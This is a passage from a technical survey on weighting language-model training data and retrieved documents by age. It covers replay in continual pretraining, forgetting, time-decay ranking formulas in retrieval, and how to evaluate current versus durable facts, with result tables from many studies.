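Crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for mathematics. This fits the idea that durable knowledge deserves more weight, but durability may not be the only reason. Theorems stay true, which explains why old crawls remain useful but not why they were more useful than later ones. Perhaps the earlier crawls contained a larger share of good mathematical pages. How much replay a subject needs therefore depends on both how quickly it goes out of date and when the crawls covered it best.

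All these scores measure perplexity. Li and colleagues also prepared factual questions, but their models answered too few correctly for the trends to be clear.

### Other replay shares and replay weighted by age

The team tried more values of α in the shorter runs, which used 220 billion tokens in total. The table gives scores on web text from past and current months, then on current material in each subject.

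| Share of new text (α) | Web, past | Web, current | Mathematics | NumPy | Stack Overflow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.023 | 0.074 | −0.010 | 0.055 | 0.119 | 0.183 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.066 | −0.008 | 0.045 | 0.104 | 0.171 |
| 30% | 0.022 | 0.052 | −0.002 | 0.059 | 0.100 | 0.139 |
| 50% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.062 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.101 |
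| 90% | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| 100% (no replay) | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 50%, with replay weighted by age | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.087 |

On the web as a whole, replaying 10% old text removed almost half of the forgetting, and raising replay beyond 50% brought almost no further benefit. The best share of old text varied widely by subject, from the most replay for mathematics to none for Stack Overflow and PyTorch. Li and colleagues recommend using about 50% new text, or slightly more, so that the model doesn't do badly on any one subject.

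The last row shows a direct test of exponential recency weighting. Half of each round's budget went to the new month, a quarter to the ten months before it, an eighth to the ten before those, and so on, which gave the replayed text a half-life of ten months. Compared with uniform replay at the same α, this helped with PyTorch and hurt mathematics. Uniform replay with 70% new text was usually better, though not for PyTorch.

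This is evidence against using a single short half-life for everything, but not much evidence about separate half-lives for different subjects, which the team did not test. Judging by the numbers, a developer could probably get better results than any row of the table by replaying mathematics from every crawl and very little PyTorch.

The team also tried removing duplicates between months, with mixed results. In the longest runs with half replay, they removed pages that resembled ones already seen within a ten-month window. Scores for current Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 0.029 to 0.026 on changed passages and from 0.027 to 0.023 on unchanged ones. But the NumPy score worsened from 0.038 to 0.088, and the mathematics score from −0.008 to 0.002. The team suspects that in rare subjects, removing near-copies leaves too few relevant pages.

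### Why half replay still favours the present

A share of 50% for new text sounds like strong recency weighting, but old months receive more tokens in total. Month j gets half a monthly budget when it is new. In every later round t it gets another 0.5/(t − 1) of a budget. After 114 rounds its total, in monthly budgets, is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/113)

For month 10 the sum in brackets is 2.48, so the total is 1.74. The next table applies the formula to other months but leaves out the first, which also received the initial 110 billion tokens.

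| Month | Total tokens, in monthly budgets | Share of the final round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.4% |
| 57 | 0.85 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.4% |
| 114 | 0.50 | 50% |

The older half of the crawls supplies about two thirds of the tokens used in the updates, and the latest twelve months supply about 6%. If a developer shuffled the same tokens together, the mixture would be weighted heavily towards older data.

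The model is still good on current text because of the order in which it processed its training data. More than half of the tokens in the last twelve rounds come from the latest twelve months, and the last text a model processes usually has the most influence. Total token counts therefore can't show whether a series of updates favours new text. A developer comparing the series with a decay function in ordinary pretraining has to consider when each token was used.

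### Updating released models without replay

Öncel and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of a developer updating a downloaded open model. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model continued pretraining on FineWeb-Edu pages that Common Crawl had fetched after the model's cutoff, with no deliberate replay. The main runs used 6 billion tokens of the highest-rated text.

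The test used true-or-false and four-choice questions drawn from daily news between January 2020 and June 2025. The average F1 score across the six models rose by 0.043 on questions about events after the cutoff and by 0.027 on questions about earlier events, where one would expect to see forgetting. The change on recent events ranged from a gain of 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to a loss of 0.01 for the smallest Llama.

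Much of the improvement on recent questions probably came from general familiarity with recent news or from getting better at this kind of question, rather than from knowledge of specific recent events. Öncel and colleagues wrote additional questions from pages published after the training text ended, so the models could not have read about those events. Scores on these questions still rose by 0.028 on average, about two thirds of the gain on the main set. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorized their training pages.

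A test with successive updates supports the same conclusion. The team split the new text into three half-year periods and trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on them in order. The table gives the model's F1 scores after each round.

| Period of the questions | Before updating | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 | One update on all the text |
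|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| January–June 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| July–December 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| January–June 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

Three small updates did nearly as well as one large one, and the model did not lose accuracy on 2020–2023. But most of the gain on questions about early 2025 came in the first round, before the model had seen any text from that year.

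General ability changed little, and every model's average score on thirteen standard tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. Some individual abilities got worse. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which gained most on recent news, fell in accuracy from 0.64 to 0.58 on a test of common sense and from 0.92 to 0.88 on basic arithmetic.

Average accuracy also hides changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, the small OLMo 2 model went from wrong to right on 20.0% of questions and from right to wrong on 12.3%. Across 191 training setups, each additional answer gained came with about 0.6 answers lost. These figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge, because the small model started at 55% accuracy where guessing gives 50%, so many of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses.

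The learning rate again mattered more for facts than for general ability. For Gemma 3, the average score on the news questions was highest at a learning rate of about 0.00003 and fell below its starting value at 0.0003. The average on the general tests was highest at 0.0003, but most of the improvement came from three of the thirteen tests, and arithmetic got worse. A developer who chose the rate by general tests alone could therefore damage the factual knowledge the update was supposed to improve.

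Training Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 on 40 billion tokens selected with a lower quality threshold worked no better than training them on the 6 billion highest-rated tokens. In the two models checked during training, scores stopped improving within the first third of the run. The updated models kept their advantage after further training to follow instructions.

Updating a model after it has learned to follow instructions may be riskier. In *When to Review*, training the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on new Wikipedia text cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77.6% to 38.8%. With 20% uniform replay, accuracy fell to 6.8%. The replayed text didn't exercise mathematical ability, so it was unlikely to protect it, but this doesn't explain why accuracy was lower with replay than without it. Each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment needs repeating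 before anyone concludes that replay damages reasoning.

### Why unchanged facts can survive without replay

Most URLs in a new crawl have been crawled before, so an update with no planned replay still contains much old material. Öncel and colleagues give this as the main reason their models did not forget. News sites, encyclopedias and textbooks also restate old facts on new pages.

Li and colleagues found similar evidence when they measured perplexity only on proper nouns in Wikipedia. Without replay, the past-month score on unchanged passages was 0.026, about a third of the score for web text as a whole, and a falling learning rate reduced it to 0.010. The models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia several years after training on that month's crawl, either because later crawls repeated the facts or because copies of the articles took a long time to reach the crawls. Some of what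 looks like forgetting on old web pages may therefore be a loss of old formatting and phrasing.

Whether a fact survives this way depends on how many pages mention it. An update of 2.9 billion tokens contains about 2.9 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. If one page in 100,000 explains a certain theorem, the update will include about 29 pages that explain it, but it will almost certainly not include a lemma that exists on only one page. Wikipedia's facts are among the most widely copied on the web, so a test that uses them is easier than one that uses rarer facts.

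Random replay would not help much with the lemma either. The full monthly crawls behind *TiC-LM* contain between 100 billion and 500 billion tokens each. Under half replay, month 10 supplies about 5 billion tokens over 114 rounds, so any given page from it has only a 1–5% chance of being used. Replay protects the kinds of text it samples, but it can't restore facts missing from that text, which may be why Kyutai's attempt with 2020 pages achieved so little.

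### Replaying what the model has forgotten

One way to select old text is to measure what the model is losing. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let old and new text compete for places in each training batch. The score of an old example is

current loss − loss of the original model

so it is zero at the start and rises if the model forgets. For a new example, the comparison is with a copy of the model trained only on the new text, which shows how much remains to be learned. The examples with the highest scores enter the batch. The share of replay then follows from the scores, without anyone setting α.

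In an update on legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model learned the new material as well as it did with a fixed 10% of replay, but its loss on general text rose 43% less (0.071 instead of 0.125). In an update on German text, replay settled at 24% overall and concentrated on the categories that the model would otherwise have forgotten most. The method comes close to setting a separate replay share for each domain, but it requires training an extra copy of the model and scoring twice as many examples as it uses.

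*When to Review* borrows its schedule from flashcard programs. If the model predicts an example well, the example returns after one training step, then after six, then at gaps that are each about 2.5 times longer than the last. After a bad prediction, the gap goes back to one step. In the Llama test, accuracy on questions about old Wikipedia text was 51.6% with this schedule and 46.2% with uniform replay, and accuracy on school mathematics stayed at 76.7%.

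In a test of different replay shares on a smaller model, accuracy on old text was 49.6% with 20% replay but only about 23% with either 5% or 35%. A real optimum would probably not be so narrow, which gives some reason for caution.

If the developer no longer has the old text, the model can generate a substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing in this generated text eliminated forgetting in a tiny model that learned four simple tasks in turn, such as sorting and reversing digits. For a large model, the method would probably work best for common knowledge, because the model would seldom produce an obscure lemma on its own.

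Selecting old text by how badly the model now predicts it creates a problem for updates over time, which Thede and colleagues did not test. After a successful update, the model should assign a lower probability to Borrego's name as the coach of the Hornets. The selection rule would count this as forgetting and favour replaying pages that give the old answer. The effect would be small on a long match report, since one name contributes little to the average loss. It could be much larger on an old software tutorial in which most of the code has changed. Marking replayed pages with their dates might prevent this.

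## Weighting documents by age in retrieval

A developer can also weight documents by age in retrieval, when a search system ranks them for each question. The half-life is then easy to change, whereas changing it in pretraining means training the model again.

### Adding or multiplying the age term

Most systems turn the question and every document into embeddings and compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. There are two common ways to combine the similarity s with a document's age a. The additive score is

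α × s + (1 − α) × 2^(−a/h)

where h is the half-life and α sets how much similarity counts. The multiplicative score is

s × 2^(−a/h)

*Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* uses the additive form, with a default α of 0.7. TempRALM, an earlier system, also uses the additive form. *FRESCO* (2026) describes it as adding to the similarity score a term that shrinks as the gap between the document's date and the question's date grows.

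Suppose document A has a similarity of 0.80 and is 365 days old, while document B has a similarity of 0.60 and is 7 days old. The table gives their scores, with α set to 0.7 in the additive form.

| Half-life | A, additive | B, additive | A, multiplicative | B, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.56 | 0.63 | practically 0 | 0.42 |
| 10 years | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Both forms rank B first with the short half-life and A first with the long one, but the additive score switches to A once the half-life exceeds about 13 months, and the multiplicative score only once it exceeds 2.4 years. The additive score also ranks A first when the half-life is under about six days, because even a week-old document has then lost most of its freshness bonus.

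An exact match keeps most of its additive score as it ages. Its similarity of 1 keeps the score at 0.70 or above, so a new document needs a similarity of at least 0.57 to outrank it. Its multiplicative score has no such floor and falls to 0.001 after ten half-lives, when almost any new document outranks it. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2027) gives an example with ten documents and a half-life of 30 days. The closest match, with a similarity of 0.97 and an age of 55 days, ranks third by the additive score and ninth by the multiplicative one.

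The two forms also differ in whether the ranking can change as documents age. Under the multiplicative score, every document's weight halves every h days, so if B beats A for a question today, it always will. Under the additive score with a 14-day half-life, B loses its lead after nine days, when its remaining bonus no longer makes up for its lower similarity. The additive form therefore suits collections where a good old answer should regain its rank once newer documents are no longer news, while the multiplicative form suits those where an old answer is probably wrong.

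### Why age has to count before the list is cut

Comparing a question carefully with every document in a large collection is slow, so many systems first fetch the few dozen most similar documents and then rerank only those. If a system considers age only when reranking, it can't recover a new document that the first step left out.

*Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* shows how often this can happen. The collection contained 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities published between June 2025 and March 2026, and each of the five queries was for the latest vulnerabilities of a certain kind. The table gives the rank of the newest relevant description. The additive scores use a half-life of 14 days.

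| Kind of vulnerability | By similarity alone | Additive, α = 0.7 | Additive, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 90 | 5 | 2 |
| Buffer overflow | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 439 | 57 | 25 |
| Privilege escalation | 2,173 | 314 | 104 |

Only one of the five was among the 50 most similar descriptions, so reranking the top 50 could have succeeded on at most one query. Scoring the whole collection brought the newest description into the top ten for two queries with α at 0.7 and for three with α at 0.3. However, the share of the top ten that was on topic fell from 84% without the age term to 76% with α at 0.7 and 68% with α at 0.3.

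Five queries are too few to establish a half-life, and the 0.3 setting was the best of several tried on the same five. The measure also favours any ranking by age, because it rewards finding the newest relevant document even if another document has a better answer.

The same default settings failed on a second collection, a log of 849,579 computer logons, where neither of the two queries brought up the newest event. With α at 0.3 and a half-life of 3 days, both did. The likely reason is the number of events, about 1,700 a day. At the default settings, a day of age lowers an event's score by only 0.014 points, and an older event can make up the difference with a similarity just 0.02 higher. At the tuned settings, a day lowers the score by 0.14 points, and the older event needs a similarity 0.48 higher. The right half-life for ranking therefore depends on how fast documents arrive as well as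 on how long their facts last.

Scoring every document by age need not be slow. The age weight splits into two factors:

2^(−(now − t)/h) = 2^(−now/h) × 2^(t/h)

Here t is the document's date. The factor containing "now" is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect a multiplicative ranking. A system can multiply each embedding by the other factor once, when the document arrives, and ordinary inner-product search software will then return documents in the right order. The additive score needs one extra number in each embedding.

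Wei and colleagues also built a faster index, TANGO, which links documents that are close in both meaning and time. On seven collections of 500,000 to 10 million embeddings, it answered up to 3.5 times as many queries per second as the best competing index. They invented the dates because they found no public collection with real ones. Their tests measure how quickly the index finds the highest-scoring documents, so they show that ranking by age is practical at this scale, but they don't show that it gives better answers.

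### What the tests of decay rates found

In *Chronofy*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) tested weights of the form e^(−βa), where a is age and the decay rate β is 0.69 divided by the half-life. They derived β for measurements that fluctuate around an average. They measured information as a reduction in squared error, so if a reading's deviation from the average fades at a rate κ, the information it gives about the present fades at 2κ. For example, if unusual blood pressure typically gets halfway back to normal in six hours, a reading loses half its information about current blood pressure in three.

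The table shows their main results. For the two collections of political events, the system predicted later events from earlier ones. The score was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 for a right answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second, and so on. For the news questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from the five highest-ranked passages.

| Test | Queries | Measure | Age ignored | Plain recency | Best decay |
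|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political events, ICEWS14 | 7,535 | MRR | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.608 |
| Political events, GDELT | 330,827 | MRR | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.293 |
| News questions | 897 | Accuracy | 0.450 | 0.381 | 0.488 |

Plain recency hurt results in all three tests, while a well-chosen decay rate improved them. The best rate varied widely, from 10 for ICEWS14 to 0.3 for GDELT. In the hospital records of 100 patients, it was 0.05 for laboratory results, 0.001 for vital signs and prescriptions, and 0 for diagnoses, so the best ranking of diagnoses ignored age.

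These rates are hard to interpret. The paper gives no unit of time for β, so a rate of 10 on one dataset may not be comparable with 0.05 on another. The value of 10 was also the highest rate reported for ICEWS14, so the optimum may be higher. Syed and colleagues suggest a rate of about 5 for vital signs when they introduce the method, but the best rate in their own test was 5,000 times lower. Evidently, a rate can rank records well without matching how long the facts in them stay current.

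Their results support separate rates for very different kinds of record, such as diagnoses and laboratory results, but give little support for finer distinctions. Within GDELT, the best rate ranged from 0.3 for public statements to 0.6 for cutting off relations, but a single rate of 0.3 for everything scored 0.293 and a single rate of 0.5 scored 0.292.

Karhade judged the use of one rate much more harshly. The test used simulated data covering five years, with 118,247 records of four kinds whose characteristic lifetimes ranged from 20 days to about eight years. The 200 queries were each for the current value of something. A record's score was its similarity to the query multiplied by the estimated chance that it was still current. The main measure, nDCG@5, is higher when relevant records fill the first five places.

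| Ranking | nDCG@5 | Share of top five relevant | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age ignored | 0.274 | 25.3% | 0.457 |
| One decay rate for everything | 0.015 | 1.4% | 0.035 |
| A rate for each kind of record | 0.241 | 25.6% | 0.233 |
| Rates also adjusted for context and individual | 0.260 | 26.3% | 0.268 |

Using a single decay rate did 18 times worse than ignoring age. Using separate rates recovered nearly all of the loss on nDCG@5 but did not beat ignoring age, and it still ranked the first relevant record much lower, as measured by MRR.

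Karhade illustrates the danger with a cancer patient whose records include a genetic mutation found 160 days ago and several blood pressure readings more than 100 days old. With a single 90-day lifetime, the useless readings rank above the mutation, which is still present and determines the treatment. With separate lifetimes, the mutation ranks second, just below the current treatment.

### Why the verdicts on a single rate differ

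A single decay rate raised the GDELT score by 49% but lowered Karhade's 18-fold. Tuning explains part of the difference. As the half-life gets longer, the ranking approaches one that ignores age, so the best single rate can never do worse than no decay on the data used to choose it. Syed and colleagues tried several rates. Karhade does not report doing so, so the 18-fold loss is a result for one particular rate. Even on ICEWS14, a rate of 0.5 did slightly worse than ignoring age, while a rate of 10 did better.

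The simulated data probably exaggerated the loss as well. Any decay rate ranks the latest value of a fact above its earlier values, and the latest is normally the current one, so a score near zero must mean that newer records about other things ranked above it. Karhade replaced embeddings with a simple check of whether the type of relation matched, so another patient's newer blood pressure reading may have counted as an equally good match. Real embeddings of text that names the patient should distinguish the two readings at least partly.

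The studies also measured success differently. A test that rewards finding the newest relevant document favours decay by design, whereas Karhade's measure gave full credit to any record that was still current, however old. Together, the results suggest that a single decay rate is acceptable for a collection whose documents age at similar speeds, provided the developer tunes it and compares it with no decay, but that it is a serious risk for a mixed collection.

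Separate half-lives can also cause a ranking error. Suppose someone asks how to fit a line in PyTorch. A relevant manual page is 60 days old, with a similarity of 0.85 and a half-life of 14 days. A page on the mathematics has a similarity of 0.50 and a half-life of 700 years. With α at 0.7, the manual page scores 0.61 and the mathematics page scores 0.65, because a durable page always gets the full freshness bonus. Domain shares prevented a similar side effect in pretraining. In retrieval, a developer could compare freshness only among documents of the same kind, or use the age term only to choose between documents with similar content.

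### Counting age from the date in the question

For many questions, a retriever should look for documents from the right period rather than the newest ones. The best page for finding out who coached the Hornets in 2019 is probably from 2019. *Re3* (2025) therefore separates the task of matching the date a question asks about from the task of choosing the freshest of several versions of a document.

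In the news test in *Chronofy*, retrieval worked best when it measured each passage's distance from the date the question asked about instead of from the present. This method placed 50% of the needed evidence in the top five results, compared with 34% for similarity alone and 20% with plain recency. However, the test supplied those dates. When software tried to work them out from the wording, it succeeded for only 37.8% of the questions, and the gain in accuracy fell from 3.8 percentage points to 0.9, or about eight questions out of 897.

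A date filter is the simplest alternative to decay. For a question about what people knew in July 2022, the system removes everything published later. This reliably excludes later information but keeps every earlier document, however old, so a developer may want to set a start date too.

Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, first sort questions into current, historical and timeless ones. For current questions, their system prefers the latest document when several match equally well. For historical questions, it searches a window of one year either side of a named year, or five years either side for a decade, and widens the window if it finds nothing.

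On 500 questions from TimeQA, a test built from Wikipedia, this system found a passage matching the right answer 29.6% of the time. The rate was 27.0% with a fixed window of two years either side, a difference that could be chance, and 23.4% with a ranker that used exponential decay. The decay ranker was at a disadvantage because it lacked a reranking model that the others had. The stored dates were also poor, since each passage carried the first date mentioned in it, or 1 January 1970 if it mentioned none.

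Agarwal and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that most of the benefit came from restricting the search to the right person and choosing the right sentence. This fits the explanation of Karhade's result, since ranking by age harms results most when it brings in documents on other subjects.

Ranking laws and regulations by publication date alone can return the wrong rule. If a university changes its graduation rules but lets students enrolled before 2021 follow the old ones, the newest rule is the wrong answer for someone who enrolled in 2020. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between the date in the question and the interval during which each clause was in force. The distance is zero inside the interval and grows outside it. Adding this measure to existing search methods improved nDCG@10 by up to 28.6%.

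That result comes from 12,000 Korean questions and a set of documents, all generated by a language model. The data include every date needed to answer the questions, whereas TimeQA supplies only about a fifth of the dates its questions need. The formula also gives time at least half of the weight for every question, even one that mentions no date, which would be too much for a question about a theorem.

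Retrieval should sometimes rank older documents higher. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a ranking for scientific papers that uses e^(−a/h), which falls with age, for questions about current research. For questions about a field's foundations, it gives more weight to 1 − e^(−a/h), which rises with age. A student asking where least squares came from would then get older sources first.

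### Replacing old records outright

If a system has data showing that one record has superseded another, it can retire the old record immediately. Decay reduces the old record's weight much more slowly. With a two-year half-life, a page naming a team's previous coach still has 97% of its weight a month after the team appoints a new one. Retirement also doesn't affect durable records, because nothing replaces them.

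*When Old Facts Return* (2026) compares a memory that retires superseded records with one that sorts records by when they entered the system, and with a language model told to prefer recent statements. It warns that sorting by time can sacrifice relevance, and that the instructed model can still pick the wrong value. Sorting by entry time can also favor outdated facts. If the system rereads a 2019 page today, the page's record of a team's former coach becomes the newest one.

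Blocking retired values from returning would prevent this, but it would also block values that become correct again. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) collected data in which the title of world's richest person passed from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, then to Jeff Bezos, back to Arnault and back to Musk, all between January and June 2024. A reliable system therefore has to store both when each value became true and when the system read the page.

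Retirement works best for structured records, such as database entries or manuals for numbered software versions. It is harder in ordinary prose because the system first has to detect that two sentences on different pages describe the same fact, and one page may contain both a superseded fact and several durable ones. Decay remains useful for prose because it needs only the document's date.

### When retrieved pages disagree

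Even when retrieval ranks documents well, the model can choose the wrong page. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave thirteen models 144 difficult questions about recent facts. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with web search. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed with search, the main cause was that they found the right answer but conflicting evidence misled them.

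The team then fixed the documents in advance to find out what misleads a model. In two existing tests, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the right one, so a model could pass by always choosing the newest. Hu and colleagues added newer pages that answered a slightly different question, old pages with refreshed dates, and newly written false pages. The table gives GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy in percent.

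| Documents supplied with the right ones | Model reads everything | Reranked by similarity and age | Model first filters the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | – | – |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 54.9 | 52.8 |
| The same plus false and re-dated pages, sources shown | 43.1 | 40.3 | 57.6 |
| The same with sources hidden | 34.0 | 33.3 | 43.1 |

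Reranking by age made almost no difference, given that each question is worth 0.7 points. Outdated pages did the least harm, so an age term had little to correct. It also can't detect an old page with a new date. Asking the model to judge each document first helped much more with false pages, but it made results considerably worse for one of the three models tested.

Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when outdated pages carried the correct page's date and the correct page carried an old one. Oh and colleagues swapped the dates on two versions of a Wikipedia page, and their models lost far more accuracy. Models therefore already use the dates in their input, and putting accurate dates next to each passage may help more than carefully tuning a half-life.

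### Whether retrieval makes recency weighting in training unnecessary

If retrieval can supply current facts, a developer might train on old and new text alike. Liu and colleagues tested part of this idea with three models whose training data ended in 2023. They asked the models about facts from before 2024 and facts dated between January 2024 and October 2025. For the newer facts, a database of dated records supplied the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

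| Model and method | Facts from before 2024 | Single facts from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, memory only | 61.3 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o, plain retrieval | 9.9 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, memory only | 46.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the new facts | 35.1 | 71.2 |

Retrieval worked better than fine-tuning for newer facts, but it reduced accuracy on older ones far more. The database held only records from 2024 and 2025, so a search for the richest person in 2014 returned irrelevant newer names, and the models evidently used these instead of what they had learned in training. Including old documents would probably have prevented much of this loss, which is a good reason to keep old text in a search index even when it ranks low.

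Liu and colleagues fixed this by having the model write down what it had learned in training about the period and adding that to the retrieved records in date order. GPT-4o then scored 64.0% on the older facts and 96.3% on the newer ones. Without the facts from training, accuracy on the older questions fell to 6.3%. Their system also ranked records by an additive score that decays with distance from the period in the question. Removing this score lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on single newer facts and by 11.9 on questions that combined several sources.

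Retrieval still depends on what the model learned in training, and outdated knowledge can interfere with it. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) notes that models, especially larger ones, tend to fall back on what they learned in training when the supplied text contains both supporting and conflicting evidence. If five retrieved pages name two different coaches, a model that learned mostly from 2019 text may choose Borrego, the coach in 2019. A model trained on more recent text would lean toward the current coach.

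Training on newer text doesn't guarantee that a model will give up-to-date answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines open models that had learned a newer fact but still gave the outdated one by default. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases. The test included only facts that the models could demonstrably produce, and adding a date can't supply facts they never learned. Where it works, this method takes much less compute than retraining.

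In Hu and colleagues' results, models' accuracy from memory correlates at 0.92 with their accuracy with search. Current knowledge may help a model search and judge what it finds, but stronger models also answer better both from memory and with search for other reasons. None of these studies gives the same search results to two models that differ only in the age of their training text, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

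Retrieval helps most with facts that people ask about directly and that obviously change, such as a coach's name or a share price. For these, a developer with a good search system has less reason to down-weight old training text, which risks losing durable knowledge. Recent training text matters more where nothing prompts a search, such as when a model writes the outdated function `torch.lstsq` from memory in the middle of a long program.

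## Testing whether recency weighting helped and what it cost

To test recency weighting, a developer can train two models that differ only in how their training text is weighted by age, then ask both the same questions. In each domain, the developer should score answers about current facts separately from answers about durable ones.

### Three sets of questions for each domain

| Set | Example | Expected effect of recency weighting |
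|---|---|---|
| Changed facts | Who coaches the Charlotte Hornets? | Accuracy should rise |
| Durable facts | In what year was the Battle of Waterloo? | Accuracy should stay the same |
| Past values | Who coached the Hornets in 2019? | Accuracy may fall |

The test should use facts that changed well before the training cutoff, so that people had time to write about the changes. Questions about past values test whether the model can still give the answers that newer ones replaced. A model could fail on Borrego and still give the correct date of Waterloo. How much that failure matters depends on what people use the model for.

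The durable facts need the most care, because a fact that stayed the same for a month may still change later. If coaching jobs have a half-life of two years, about 97% of coaches keep theirs in any given month. Recent text helps a model answer questions about those coaches, so a test set with many such questions could hide the damage that recency weighting does to older knowledge. Relations that cannot change, such as a person's birthplace, are better. The set should also include facts that appear mainly on old pages, such as the obscure lemma. A developer can write these questions from the oldest pages in the corpus, after checking that recent pages don't repeat the answers.

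### Building the sets from Wikipedia and Wikidata

*TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to build such sets automatically by comparing consecutive monthly copies of Wikidata from August to December 2021. A fact counted as unchanged if the same subject, relation and value appeared in both copies, and as changed if the value was different or new.

They kept a changed fact only if its subject's Wikipedia article was new or changed that month and contained the fact's value. They also removed values longer than five words and limited how often any subject, relation or value could appear. This left 1,776 of the 1.2 million candidate changes between August and September, along with 6,935 unchanged facts.

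The table shows perplexity on both sets after one update of a model with 774 million parameters. The figures are high because the test phrases join a subject, relation and value without forming natural sentences.

| Training text for the update | Changed facts | Unchanged facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 386 | 375 |
| All of Wikipedia | 360 | 379 | 370 |
| Only the changed text | 284 | 409 | 347 |
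| Changed text with replay | 275 | 338 | 306 |

Training only on the changed text improved the average by 8% but made the model worse on unchanged facts. By the third monthly update, its perplexity on those facts was 33% higher than that of the model without updates. Replay did best on both sets in the first month, but that update took about 6 hours of training, compared with 2.5 hours for the changed text alone.

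Some of the "changed" facts had not changed. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that editors may have just added old information, and Shrinivasan and Razniewski's check of footballers' entries suggests that this is common. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that extracts Wikidata's complete edit history, including edits to the dates attached to a value. A developer could use it to filter the changes by start date.

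*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* includes a change of office-holder only if one person's term ended as the next person's began, both served a minimum time, and only one person can hold the post at once. These criteria left 8,746 changes, including new heads of government, chief executives and head coaches.

Later test sets are larger or record more about each answer. *Carpe Diem* (2023) uses Wikipedia copies from February to August 2023 and checks for outdated answers as well as updated ones. Li and colleagues extended the *TemporalWiki* method to 61 months for TiC-LM, with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages for each month. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) uses 506,035 questions collected from Wikidata changes between February and July 2024, and pairs changed facts with similar facts whose answers should stay the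 same.

Only 10,409 of those half a million questions came with dates, so a developer who needs dated changes would have far fewer to work with. *StaleBench* (2026) started with 5,839 dated facts, but only 892 met its criteria of having a single value in every year and changing at least once between 2010 and 2020.

### Keeping everything else equal

The weighted and unweighted models should have the same design, number of training tokens and mix of domains. Text quality should also be equal across years. Kyutai's experiment suggested that newer crawls contain better text, which could raise the weighted model's scores even on subjects that never change. A developer can reduce this problem by sampling each year's documents so that their quality scores have the same distribution.

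Agarwal and Nenkova recommend testing on several years, because any one year can be unusual. For example, Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so posts from 2018 are longer and mention more names. A test on that year alone could greatly overstate the benefit of recent training data. They also found that choosing a model's settings with data from the test year can exaggerate this benefit, so they used data from the training period instead.

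Each model needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Agarwal and Nenkova averaged three runs. Suppose accuracy varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.3 points. Adding test questions would not reduce this variation between runs. Few developers can afford to train a large model five times, so most will probably have to measure the variation on smaller models.

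Finally, evaluators should split the results by how well known each subject is, because an average over mostly popular facts can hide a loss of accuracy on obscure ones. Thede, Roth and colleagues found that five models were less accurate on facts involving names that appeared less often in a large training corpus. Wikipedia page views did not predict accuracy consistently, so it is probably better to split the results by counting mentions in the training text.

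### How many questions a test needs

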